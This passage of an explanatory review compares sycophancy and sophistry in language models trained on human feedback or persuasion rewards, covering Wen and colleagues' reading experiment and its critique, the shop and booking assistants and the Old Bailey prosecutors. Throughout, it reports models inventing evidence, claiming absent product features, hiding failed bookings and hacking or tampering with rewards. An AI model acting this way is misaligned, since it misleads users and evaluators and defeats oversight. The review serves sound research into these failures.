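That is fair as a criticism of the original training curve, but sophistry does not require correctness to fall. If the reward rose in that run while accuracy stayed near chance, as their note on the reward curves implies, then something other than correctness must have improved. Better-sounding arguments are an obvious candidate. Checking this would require people to read the answers, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study.

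The new prompts also told both models that a checker would compare each quotation with the passage and mark any that did not match, and that unmatched quotations deserved no trust. The check is sensible, and the earlier debate study by Khan and colleagues, which supplied the human verdicts for the task-specific reward, had used one. But it directly counters the fabricated quotations that had fooled Wen and colleagues' raters, so a developer who supplied the passage without a quotation checker might get a less reassuring result.

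Even the fully repaired model was wrong 28% of the time, and training may have made its errors more or less convincing. In the worst case, raters' false positive rate would have risen from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original experiment. Before training, 51 of every 100 answers were wrong, and raters would have approved about 24 of them. After training, 28 were wrong, and raters would have approved about 20. Raters would therefore approve slightly fewer wrong answers overall, but each wrong answer would be more likely to fool them. Asking timed raters to judge this model's wrong answers from before and after training would show whether its errors became more convincing.

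Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the task-specific version, but they see no reason it would avoid the same problems. They looked at programming only briefly. The experiment's code cut off roughly 30–35% of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. They suggest that this limit might have taught the model to write dense code, which would also be hard to read. In an earlier version of the critique on the forum LessWrong (2025), they wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the programming effect.

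### The reply from Wen and colleagues

The LessWrong version also contains a reply from the original researchers. They say they deliberately withheld the article from the reward model to simulate a person who hasn't read it, because people with limited time can't check every answer against a long article. They also say that earlier research on supervising stronger models gave judges less information than the model had.

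This defence of the task-specific reward model is reasonable but limited. A hurried person can still search for a quotation or read one relevant page, as the raters in the human study could. Chandna and colleagues also point out that judges in the earlier debate research had help, such as verified quotations or an opposing argument. And the defence doesn't apply to the general reward model, which was trained on Chatbot Arena votes on visitors' own prompts and is the version the critics reran.

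Wen and colleagues defend the shortened passages by replying that truncation is common in popular training software. They add that the leading laboratories may have the resources for long inputs, but many other companies do not. That may well be true, but developers who knew that most of their questions had become unanswerable would surely choose shorter passages or different questions. A rater's lack of time is also no reason to hide the passage from the model that has to answer.

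The two groups also disagree about whether the sophistry was "unintended". Chandna and colleagues think the setup pushed the model so hard towards misleading arguments that the result should count as sophistry induced on purpose. Wen and colleagues answer that they never prompted, trained or rewarded the model to deceive people, and that giving a model a reward it can exploit is different from telling it to do so. They call intentionality a spectrum and maintain that the sophistry was unintended.

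On the definition used here, Wen and colleagues have the stronger argument on this point. Nobody designed the training to produce convincing falsehoods, and if the truncation was a bug, the result was even less intended. Their claim that the behaviour emerges from "standard, innocuous practices" is harder to defend. In their reply, they describe the work as a *model organism*, a model in which researchers set up a problem in order to study it, and call the flaws in the reward models part of the design. In the paper, they had distinguished their work from earlier studies that used brittle rewards designed to be hacked, and that contrast is much weaker if the flaws were deliberate.

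### What the experiment still supports

The critique does not undermine the raters' verdicts. With the passage in front of them and money at stake, they accepted the same false answers more often after PPO had improved the arguments. The reward models had not been trained on these raters' verdicts on these answers, so the policy was exploiting weaknesses in the reward that people shared to some extent. Whether people would share those weaknesses was the least certain step in the original hypothesis, and the missing passage does not explain why they did.

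*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) independently supports part of this. Participants judged eight AI answers and earned a bonus for each correct verdict. Those who saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards accepted more of the answers as correct. The study did not compare models before and after RLHF, so it shows that explanations can win approval but not that RLHF makes them better at winning it.

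The size of the reading effect is weak evidence about deployed assistants, whose developers would normally give them the document that a question is about. Chandna and colleagues think the effects are probably much inflated, but accept that training on human feedback can in principle reward misleading people. The programming result is less doubtful, because the policy received most of the problem descriptions in full. But it rests on ten raters and on a reward that the researchers built from two simple tests. It is decent evidence that training on weak tests produces programs that fool people who write similar tests, and only indirect evidence about reward models that learn from human preferences.

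A narrower interpretation fits both sets of reading-comprehension results. When the policy can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognize it, training can improve little except the argument. The covariance formula gives the same result. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and 20% of both the right and the wrong answers have polished arguments. A reward model without access to the passage scores polished answers 1 and plain ones 0. At $\beta = 1$, the share of polished answers doubles to 40%, while correctness stays at 50%.

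If the reward model now sees the passage and adds 2 points for a right answer, and the policy can read the passage too, correctness rises to 88%. But 40% of the remaining wrong answers are still polished, as before, because polish is still rewarded. (These numbers are invented.) Restoring the passage adds a reason to be right, but it removes the advantage of a polished falsehood only if the reward model uses the passage to mark such arguments down, as it might with a quotation checker. So the rise to 72% shows that the model learned to read, but not whether its mistakes became more persuasive.

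The narrower reading may also be too narrow, because a model can learn to mislead a judge that has all the information. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. The reward came from a smaller, fixed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which read the whole problem and the solution and judged whether the final answer was correct. The judge could solve about two thirds of such problems itself.

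In the version with no opposing critic, accuracy peaked at about 73%, then fell while the reward kept rising, as the policy wrote more wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Training on the real answer key reached about 77%, so the policy could still have become more accurate. With an even weaker judge, the exploitation started sooner. This suggests that what matters most is how well the judge can check the policy's answers, and that a judge without the passage is an extreme case of one that checks badly. A run in which accuracy is still rising, like the repaired reading experiment, may have stopped before the decline. However, the judge in this experiment was a language model, and people might not have accepted the same solutions.

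Pressure to persuade doesn't always make falsehoods more convincing, either. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models trained by reinforcement learning to argue cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court, before another model. The researchers took fabricated claims from the start, middle and end of training and asked models from each stage whether the claims were real evidence. The later fabrications were easier to identify, the opposite of what Wen and colleagues' human raters experienced. The models also got worse at recognizing fabrications as training went on. A model trained to persuade may therefore fabricate more evidence without becoming more skilful at it, and whether its fabrications succeed depends on who judges them.

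## Other experiments that reward satisfaction or persuasion

In the disputed reading experiment, the model usually couldn't find the right answer, so it had little to learn except how to argue. Other researchers have trained models that had the relevant facts, and they still learned to make false claims that pleased or persuaded the listener. But most of these experiments used simulated listeners, and some rewarded persuasion directly, which ordinary RLHF does not do.

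### A shop assistant trained on satisfaction

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took the title of *Machine Bullshit* from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" to mean speech produced without regard for its truth. They compared two small models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The trained models came from an earlier paper of theirs, and they rely on that paper to explain who gave the ratings.

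In the main test, a customer chose between three products and saw only their prices, while the assistant also saw a list of their features. The customer asked for a particular feature, such as a HEPA filter in a vacuum cleaner, and the researchers varied the information in the list about the cheapest product. Another language model read each reply and recorded whether the assistant had claimed that this product had the feature. The figures are for Llama 3 8B.

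| What the assistant's list shows | Claims the feature, before RLHF | Claims the feature, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The bottom row matters most for the dispute over Wen and colleagues' experiment. The assistant had been told that the feature was missing but still claimed it was there about two thirds of the time, so a lack of information can't explain the result. Llama 2 7B did much the same, going from 18.8% to 70.9%.

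The researchers also asked the models directly whether the product had the feature and treated the probability of a "yes" as the model's belief. Their Bullshit Index measures how loosely the claims follow these beliefs:

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

where $p$ is the belief, $y$ is 1 if the model claims the feature and 0 if it denies it, and $r$ is the correlation between them. The index is 0 if the claims follow the beliefs perfectly and 1 if they are unrelated. It rose by 0.285 after RLHF. Liang and colleagues conclude that training had made the models less committed to reporting the truth, rather than more confused about it. (The probability of a first word is a rough measure of belief, as they acknowledge.)

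This is closer to sophistry than to sycophancy, because the customer has no opinion about which product has the filter. In the model of Anna and Ben, an unsupported claim did not count as evidence, but here it does, because the assistant is the customer's only source of information. However, the customer does *hope* that the cheapest product will do, and the false claim fulfils that hope. Reversing the customer's wish would help to distinguish sophistry from sycophancy. If the assistant told one customer that a vacuum cleaner was bagless and another that it took bags, depending on what each wanted, then much of its behaviour would consist of pleasing the customer.

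### How the researchers scored misleading language

After RLHF, more than 80% of replies got the top satisfaction rating of 5, which Liang and colleagues report as a 48% increase. They also looked for four kinds of misleading language. *Empty rhetoric* sounds impressive but has no content, and *weasel words* such as "may" or "many experts say" avoid a definite statement. *Paltering* means misleading people with true statements, usually by leaving something out. An *unverified claim* is a confident assertion without support.

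In one example of paltering, a customer needs a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Before training, the assistant recommends a $302 model that has one. After training, it recommends a $268 model that "may meet your requirement" and praises its price and bagless design. It doesn't mention that this model's filter type is missing from the list.

The researchers gave these definitions to OpenAI's o3-mini and had it check each reply for each kind. In the shopping test, paltering rose by 57.8%, unverified claims by 55.6%, empty rhetoric by 39.8% and weasel words by 26.8%. The increases were much smaller on a broader set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 assistant roles (between 8% and 10%) and on political questions (between 4% and 10%).

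These scores are less reliable than the table of product claims, which needs less interpretation because the list shows what the assistant had been told. When 1,200 people judged a sample of replies, they barely agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for weasel words. The AI judge matched the majority of human judges in 70% of cases for paltering and 90% for unverified claims. In a second study, about nine in ten people agreed with the AI judge after reading its reasoning, but the reasoning may have swayed them.

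Liang and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of language harmed the customer's final choice. Holding the other three kinds constant, paltering (true but selective statements) in a reply lowered their measure of the customer's benefit by 0.49 before RLHF and by 0.89 after. The harm from unverified claims hardly changed. If these estimates are right, paltering had become the trained model's most damaging kind of language, and a checker that looked only for false sentences would miss it.

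### The same thumbs-up can reward agreement or a hidden error

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models to earn a thumbs-up from users played by language models. The same training method produced agreement and concealment in separate environments. The main experiments trained Llama 3 8B, and similar problems appeared in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

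In the political environment, the assistant could infer the user's opinion from the question. It agreed with that opinion fairly often before training, and training led it to agree strongly even with extreme opinions. This is clearly sycophancy, and the assistant hardly needed to persuade the user.

In the booking environment, the user asks the assistant to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to rate the assistant lower when it mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it continued without mentioning the error, or questioned whether the trip was a good idea. The user wants the booking but has no opinion on whether the tool worked, so the assistant is hiding an error from the rater, as in Lang and colleagues' example of the suppressed installation log.

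In a third environment, which comes closer to persuasion, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. But the researchers had arranged for users who went ahead to have a good experience and give better ratings afterwards, a setup the researchers admit is unrealistic.

The researchers chose what each group of simulated users would reward, so these results don't show that agreement and concealment share a cause. Williams and colleagues report, however, that harmful behaviour learned in one environment often carried over to others, which suggests that a model can learn something more general than a single behaviour. But carry-over between two environments that both reward agreement would be little evidence about sophistry.

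The assistant also learned which users to mislead. In a therapy environment, some users wanted encouragement for things like drug use and rewarded the assistant for giving it. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the assistant learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. This limit seems to matter more for sycophancy, which depends on what a particular person thinks, than for invented evidence that would convince almost anyone.

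Two attempts to prevent these behaviours partly backfired. The first mixed ordinary safety data into the training. Even when safety data made up as much as three quarters of the total, it did little to reduce the harmful advice in the therapy environment, but it improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests were already poor at detecting the problem. The sycophancy tests, from Sharma and colleagues, often showed no change even when every simulated user had rewarded bad behaviour.

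The second attempt used GPT-4o-mini to remove problematic conversations before training. In the booking environment, this stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, it learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. This was harder for the filter to detect.

This study's obvious weakness is that no real user gave feedback. The simulated users in the therapy environment followed instructions to reward behavior that many real people would mark down. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of such users would be enough, and their 2% result supports this. The booking case needs an even weaker assumption, since any user who can't see the error might thank the assistant for a booking that doesn't exist.

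### Persuading a listener who starts out opposed

A listener who already disagrees is a useful test for separating sophistry from sycophancy, because a model gains nothing by agreeing with that listener. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* used this design in its Old Bailey trials. The model played the prosecutor and another language model, Qwen3.5-35B, played the juror. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, and the prosecutor made three arguments. After each one, the juror stated the probability that the defendant was guilty. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was

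$$\text{reward} = \mu_3 - \mu_0$$

where $\mu_0$ is the juror's probability of guilt at the start and $\mu_3$ is the probability after the third argument. A "stubborn" juror started at 10% and had instructions to change its mind reluctantly. A prosecutor who agreed with this juror that the defendant was probably innocent would earn nothing.

Training made Qwen3 4B a much more persuasive prosecutor. The stubborn juror's belief in guilt rose by an average of 49 percentage points before training, to about 59%, and by 86 points after training, to about 96%. A single juror who followed Bayes' rule and shifted by these averages would be treating the arguments as roughly 13-to-one evidence of guilt before training and 216-to-one evidence afterwards.

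The evidence in the case files had not changed. The prosecutors invented about one piece of evidence per trial before training and more than six after 100 training steps. Two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, both showed a more than fourfold increase, although their instructions asked them to be honest about what they presented. In one theft case, the trained prosecutor produced a handwritten confession and surveillance video from a pub. (The Old Bailey records end in 1913.)

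The trained 4B model fabricated evidence in 73% of trials against a neutral juror who started at 50%, and in nearly all trials against the stubborn juror. The fabrication also carried over to two tasks the model hadn't trained on, selling a house viewing and giving nutrition advice.

This experiment separates sophistry from sycophancy well, but the juror was much too easy to fool. Its instructions said that the prosecutor might leave out evidence but that "the evidence they do reveal is always true". A juror who believes this has no reason to doubt a surveillance video, however absurd. The result shows that a reward for changing beliefs encourages fabrication when the listener trusts every exhibit. It doesn't show that the fabrications would convince a person. They might not, since at a given stage of training, even the prosecutor models found the later fabrications easier to identify than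 the earlier ones.

The conclusion the prosecutor argued for could also be true, since some of the defendants were presumably guilty. The experiment measures support that goes beyond the evidence, whether or not the verdict is correct.

### Penalizing fabrication, and what it cost

Across 8,800 trials, the tactics most strongly associated with a change in the juror's belief included misrepresenting evidence, inventing it and telling the juror what to believe. Logical argument was also associated with a change. The reward didn't distinguish between these tactics, and the researchers tried several ways to make training favour the honest ones.

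The prosecutor first received a list of 31 permitted tactics and 11 forbidden ones. This reduced the use of forbidden tactics by 6.2% in the 4B model and 13.8% in the 8B model. Training on 614 examples of clean arguments before reinforcement learning helped more. With examples from GPT-5.4 mini, the reductions were 45.1% and 16.4%, respectively. But once the models were trained only to change the juror's belief, they soon went back to the forbidden tactics. Sometimes their written reasoning identified which tactics were forbidden, and they still used them.

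Penalties had a more lasting effect. An auditing model with access to the real evidence checked each trial, and the prosecutor lost 0.3 from its reward for every type of forbidden tactic it used. A prosecutor can gain at most 0.9 against a juror starting at 10%, so using three types of forbidden tactic would cancel even a perfect result. These penalties, combined with the list of tactics and the examples from GPT-5.4 mini, cut forbidden tactics by 72.1% in the 4B model and 60.5% in the 8B model after 200 steps.

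Prosecutors trained with that combination were less persuasive. The shift in the juror's belief grew by 31.0% and 48.5% during training, compared with about 76% and 132% with no penalty and the ordinary prompt. Some of that difference came from evidence that didn't exist, so losing it isn't a real loss.

The penalties worked better on pressure tactics than on distortions such as fabrication, possibly because the penalty counted types of tactic. A prosecutor who invented six exhibits was therefore penalized no more than one who invented a single exhibit. Penalizing each invention might work better, though the experiment did not test this.

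The researchers also trained the prosecutors to recognize fabricated evidence. The models became almost perfect at this but used forbidden tactics about as often as before, because this reward gave them no reason to avoid fabrication.

### What happens with human listeners

Evidence from people matters more, because they are harder to fool than a juror told to trust the prosecutor. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 adults in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. In each conversation, the model argued for an assigned position, and participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after.

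To optimize for persuasion, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This is best-of-N sampling that selects for predicted opinion change instead of human approval.

On two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, this method increased persuasion by 2.32 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Both effects are modest. An AI fact-checker with web search judged accuracy, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. On commercial models, the same method increased persuasion by only about 0.6 points.

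Some kinds of persuasion training reduced accuracy, but fine-tuning the open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations raised it by 4.89 points. This fine-tuning didn't make the models significantly more persuasive.

Instructions caused larger drops in accuracy. Telling a model to use facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies, but it reduced the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. In the 500 conversations that the researchers' analysis predicted would be most persuasive, the models made an average of 22.1 checkable claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% overall. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, against an overall average of about one.

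The false claims may not have made the models more persuasive. Conditions with more claims changed people's minds more, but for a given number of claims, having more inaccurate ones made no detectable difference. Telling Llama 405B to use made-up information didn't make it more persuasive either, though this test is weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore lean towards thinking that inaccuracy is a by-product of packing in more information.

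In that case, inaccuracy spreads without being rewarded itself, as the covariance formula allows. If true and false claims are equally persuasive, rewarding a model for making many claims does little to encourage accuracy. More claims also leave people less time to check each one. If a conversation with 22 claims lasted the average nine minutes, people would have about 25 seconds per claim, including the time to read and reply.

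Sycophancy can't explain the opinion changes, because the researchers assigned the models' positions in advance. The average effect was 9.4 points overall and 15.2 points among participants who initially disagreed. Agreeing with those participants' existing views would not have moved them. The larger effect doesn't prove that they were easier to persuade, because they had further to move.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), supports the idea that volume matters. It compared AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters who had researched the issues and could win cash bonuses. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. The AI averaged 294 words per reply and the debaters averaged 54. When the researchers limited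 the AI to messages of human length at human speed, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. But the researchers prompted these models to persuade rather than training them to, so the comparison doesn't show how persuasion training affects accuracy.

### Why rewarding persuasion differs from rewarding preference

An assistant trained on ordinary preferences can win approval without changing anyone's mind. Suppose one developer rewards approval, and another rewards any increase in belief in X, the false claim about knuckles. As in the earlier example, Anna begins 70% sure of X and Ben 20% sure.

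| Reply | Reward for approval | Reward for belief in X |
|---|---|---|
| Anna hears a bare "X" | 1 | 0 |
| Anna hears "X" with the invented study | 1 | +0.23 |
| Ben hears "X" with the invented study | 1 | +0.40 |
| Ben hears a bare "Y", which is true | 1 | 0 |
| Anna hears "Y" with an honest four-to-one argument | 1 | −0.33 |

The reward for approval is the same in every row, so a model can earn it by agreeing with Anna or by telling the truth. A model rewarded for belief in X gains nothing by agreeing with Anna and is penalized for the honest argument that corrects her. Experiments that reward persuasion therefore put much more pressure on a model to invent evidence than ordinary RLHF would, so their fabrication rates are a poor estimate of a normal assistant's.

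Ordinary comparisons have another safeguard, because the rater sees two answers. If one answer cites a study and the other points out that no such study exists, the rater at least has a reason to doubt the citation. The juror in the Old Bailey experiment heard only the prosecutor. A user who clicks thumbs-up on a single reply also has no second answer to compare it with, so this feedback is a little more like the persuasion experiments.

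Rewarding satisfaction becomes more like rewarding persuasion when the truth is disappointing. The shop assistant and the booking assistant were rewarded for user satisfaction and had no instructions to persuade anyone. When the product had the feature the user wanted, an honest answer was also satisfying. When it lacked the feature or the booking had failed, an honest answer scored badly, and the user could not tell that the pleasing answer was false. The amount of sophistry that ordinary preference training produces should therefore depend a good deal on how often its prompts create this situation, which none of these experiments measured.

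## Why the literature runs the two together

When the shop assistant promised a HEPA filter that wasn't there, the same sentence pleased the customer and gave her a false belief. Researchers often use "sycophancy" for both ways of winning approval, partly because of mixed cases like this. Another reason is that the word entered AI safety with a meaning broad enough to cover both, about three years before Wen and colleagues gave sophistry its own name.

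### A word that started out broad

In ordinary English, a sycophant flatters powerful people for personal gain. The sycophants in Cotra's story of the eight-year-old heir do more than flatter. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a paper on rating how sycophantic chatbots seem, quotes the original description, in which they do "whatever it takes to make you short-term happy" or follow the letter of your instructions, regardless of the long-term consequences. Both praising the child's ideas and falsifying the accounts would fit that description.

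*How likely is deceptive alignment?* retells the story and adds that the sycophants make the business appear to be doing well. That is closer to sophistry, because it can work even if the child had no opinion about the business beforehand.

The first experiments measured something narrower. In 2022 Perez and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions in which users introduced themselves as holding a certain view, such as on politics or philosophy, and checked whether models gave matching answers. Sharma and colleagues then used "sycophancy" in both senses within one paper. In the abstract, they describe it as matching users' beliefs at the expense of the truth, a definition that leaves out the invented X-ray study that won Ben over. Their background section has a broader definition that includes the study, since it says a sycophantic model "seeks human approval in unwanted ways".

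Some legislators use an even broader definition. A California bill on companion chatbots, SB 1119, defines "excessively sycophantic" behaviour as behaviour likely to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice". This arguably covers a model that talks a user out of a correct belief by citing an invented study.

"Sophistry" is the newer term. Wen and colleagues introduced "U-Sophistry" and "I-Sophistry" in 2024 for the unintended and intended kinds. The worry was older, and they cite a 2019 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano for the idea that people might wrongly believe they control an AI system. But in 2023, a researcher who found a model writing convincing falsehoods had no established name for it except sycophancy or a general word like deception.

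### The experiment with 266 misconceptions

Sharma and colleagues did not separate sycophancy from sophistry in their study. Besides running a regression on preference data, they tested whether people and a reward model prefer a correction to a convincing answer that confirms a user's mistake.

They took about 75 misconceptions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, and about 50 from *Maintenance Phase*, a podcast about health and diet myths. GPT-4 suggested the rest, and one of the researchers checked them using web search and GPT-4. They then sorted all 266 into eight difficulty levels by asking Claude 2 how likely each was to be true. The easiest level includes the claim that climate change is a hoax. The knuckle-cracking claim is at level three, and the hardest level includes the claim that the product of two irrational numbers is always irrational. Claude 2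 gave 76% of the claims a probability below 1%, so most of the levels differ very little by this measure.

In each test, a user states the misconception and asks for a comment. The researchers prepared three sorts of reply:

- A short correction, such as "That seems wrong to me."
- A detailed correction, which explains why the user is mistaken.
- A convincing paragraph that supports the misconception, which they called the sycophantic response.

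A version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful wrote both the detailed corrections and the sycophantic responses. For each sycophantic response, the researchers drew 4,096 attempts and kept the one a reward model scored highest. They don't describe doing this for the corrections, so the false answers were probably more polished.

Claude 2's reward model scored the sycophantic response above the short correction 95% of the time. But the sycophantic response was a persuasive paragraph and the correction was a single sentence, so the reward model may simply have been rewarding detail. Detailed corrections usually beat the sycophantic response, though on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response still scored higher 45% of the time.

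Crowd-workers then compared the sycophantic responses with the detailed corrections. Five people judged each pair, making 1,330 comparisons. They tended to prefer the corrections, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Sharma and colleagues conclude that collecting more feedback from non-experts may not be enough to eliminate sycophancy.

The effect of difficulty is informative. If the workers had chosen agreement mainly out of kindness to the user, it shouldn't have mattered much whether the mistake concerned the climate or irrational numbers. That they did worse on harder claims suggests that many of them had misjudged the facts. (A kind rater might also be less willing to indulge a notorious falsehood, so this isn't conclusive.)

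The researchers acknowledge that some of the "misconceptions" may also be true. Claude 2 would tend to give a true statement a high probability, which would put the statement in the hardest group. That group contains some debatable claims, such as that learning foreign languages improves critical thinking. A worker who preferred the "sycophantic" answer to one of these claims might have been right.

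The researchers also used the reward model to choose among answers from the model they had prompted to support the misconceptions. That model occasionally refuted a misconception despite the prompt. On the hardest misconceptions, a perfect selector choosing from 4,096 answers would have found a refutation about 75% of the time. Claude 2's reward model picked one only about 25% of the time, so it missed an available refutation on about half of these misconceptions. Selection still made the answers more truthful overall, because refutations were uncommon to begin with.

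### Agreement or persuasion?

The prompt that produced the false answers makes it hard to say which behaviour this experiment measured. It gave the model the goal to "deceive and fool humans into believing incorrect statements" and instructed it to write a subtle, persuasive paragraph in favour of the misconception. It didn't mention a user who already believed the misconception.

The model therefore wrote an argument meant to persuade anyone, and the researchers placed it after a statement from a user who happened to agree with it. The answer counts as sycophantic only because of that placement. Under the three conditions in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, the answer did not shift towards the user's view, because the model did not know about the user.

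The people judging the answers did not have to share the user's mistake either. Sharma and colleagues say that the experiment measures whether independent crowd-workers can tell convincing arguments for the truth from convincing arguments for falsehoods, which is a good description of a test for sophistry. But the workers also saw the user's mistaken view, and some may have held it themselves, so agreement could still have helped the false answers. Showing the same pairs after a neutral question would have revealed how much it helped.

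Wen and colleagues did reclassify the study. They sorted earlier work by whether anyone had deliberately steered the model towards bad behaviour, through the reward, the training data or the prompt, and by whether the model misled human evaluators. In one group, the behaviour was unintended but misled nobody. Examples are a boat in a computer game that earned points by circling and hitting the same target, and a chatbot that learned from upvotes to write longer, worse answers.

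The other group is misleading but intended. Wen and colleagues put the study by Sharma and colleagues here because of the prompt. The group also includes the "sleeper agents" of Hubinger and colleagues, models fine-tuned to write vulnerable code when a trigger appeared, and a study by Denison and colleagues that used rewards designed to be exploited. Wen and colleagues present their own experiment as the first to be both misleading and unintended, although Chandna and colleagues later argued that its setup also pushed the model towards misleading people.

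A footnote adds that the main experiments by Sharma and colleagues used natural prompts, so the label really applies only to the human study. It matters for one use of that study but not for another. Answers written on instruction cannot show that RLHF teaches models to deceive. They can show what raters and reward models reward when somebody puts a polished falsehood in front of them. (Two researchers, Ethan Perez and Samuel Bowman, are authors of both papers, so this was not a quarrel between rival groups.)

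### Reward hacking and deception

Many papers discuss the two behaviours under a shared heading, most often reward hacking. Wen and colleagues classify unintended sophistry as reward hacking, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls sycophancy a major manifestation of it. Both are right, but the term applies whenever a system scores well without doing what its developers wanted. It therefore also covers the circling boat, which involved neither agreement nor persuasion.

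Deception is a narrower heading, and it fits one behaviour better than the other. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, describe a recent taxonomy by Shi and colleagues that treats sycophancy as a kind of deception because it may lead users to form false beliefs. The invented study does this to Ben, but a bare "X" only fails to correct a belief that Anna already holds. (Real users may treat the model's agreement as evidence, in which case it also strengthens the belief.)

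### Sophistry as a worse stage of sycophancy

Some accounts place sycophancy and sophistry on a single scale, so that a model first learns to agree and later learns to argue. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* distinguishes surface sycophancy from a deeper "representation-level" form, in which a model may produce arguments that fit the user's beliefs and suppress the evidence against them. This describes Anna's case, in which a worthless argument made her surer of her false belief. But an account that treats sophistry only as a deeper form of agreement leaves out Ben's case, in which the model persuaded him of something he had doubted.

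The study by Denison and colleagues is the best evidence for some kind of progression. As Ye and colleagues summarize it, models trained in simple settings that rewarded political agreement and flattery went on to more strategic ways of getting reward, and standard harmlessness training did not reliably prevent this. The later behaviour included *reward tampering*, or interfering with the reward itself. This shows that a habit of pleasing users can lead to worse behaviour, but that behaviour was not persuasion, and by Wen and colleagues' account the study did not test whether the models misled people.

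There is also no sign that a model must learn sycophancy before sophistry. Wen and colleagues trained models on reading and programming tasks without ever showing them a user's opinion, so the models could not have practised agreeing with one during that training.

### What 70 papers and 106 experts call sycophancy

Ye and colleagues give the fullest account of how researchers use the word "sycophancy". They reviewed 70 papers published between 2023 and 2026 and sorted the behaviours in them by what the model favours and whether it does so openly or indirectly. A paper could fall into several categories.

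| What the model favours | Papers on open forms | Papers on indirect forms |
|---|---|---|
| A factual claim or piece of reasoning | 44 | 11 |
| An opinion, value or interpretation | 30 | 16 |
| The user's ability or character | 12 | 1 |
| The user's feelings | 11 | 5 |

None of these eight categories covers persuading someone who disagrees or has no view. The nearest is the indirect form for opinions, which includes selective evidence and the omission of alternatives. Both are also techniques of sophistry, but they meet the definition here only if they favour the user's own leaning. The same selective evidence would therefore count as sycophancy if the model showed it to Anna, but not if it showed it to Ben.

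The way Ye and colleagues selected papers helps to explain the gap. They looked for papers that use the term "sycophancy" for something a model does, so they would find a study of convincing falsehoods only if its researchers called the falsehoods sycophantic. The study by Wen and colleagues is not among the 70 papers.

One example is *BrokenMath*, by Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, which gave models false but well-formed mathematical statements and measured how often they responded with a convincing but flawed proof. Models did this more often on harder problems. Accepting the statement is agreement, but the proof may also persuade somebody who doubted the statement, and catching the error takes a reader who can follow the mathematics. Ye and colleagues put the paper in their largest category, along with work on models that simply drop a correct answer when a user objects.

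They also asked 106 researchers to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Nearly all (94.3%) agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but they often disagreed about what it is. On a reliability scale where 1 is perfect, the average of all the researchers' ratings scored 0.96 and a single researcher's ratings scored 0.18. So the group as a whole ranks the behaviours quite precisely, but one researcher's idea of sycophancy is a poor guide to another's.

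Switching from a correct answer to an incorrect one after the user objected got the highest average, 2.13. Presenting information selectively to support the user's opinion came third, at 1.75, just ahead of unwarranted praise. Experts therefore readily count misleading evidence as sycophancy when it supports what the user thinks. No item described a model misleading someone away from what they thought, so we can't tell from the survey whether experts would call that sycophancy too. The respondents were also mostly academics, and 47 of them had written papers in the review.

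### Whether one term is enough

The main argument for a single broad term is that both behaviours may have the same origin. In the survey, 88.7% of the experts agreed that RLHF or similar preference learning is the primary cause of sycophancy. The covariance formula also applies to anything that scores well. A developer who thinks only about agreement may also forget that a reward model can favour an invented study. Cotra's broad category avoids that mistake because it covers any behaviour that wins approval.

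Mixed cases like those in *BrokenMath* are another argument for treating sycophancy and sophistry together. When a model accepts a false theorem and writes a flawed proof of it, there may be little point in asking whether the user approved because the model agreed with them or because the proof convinced them.

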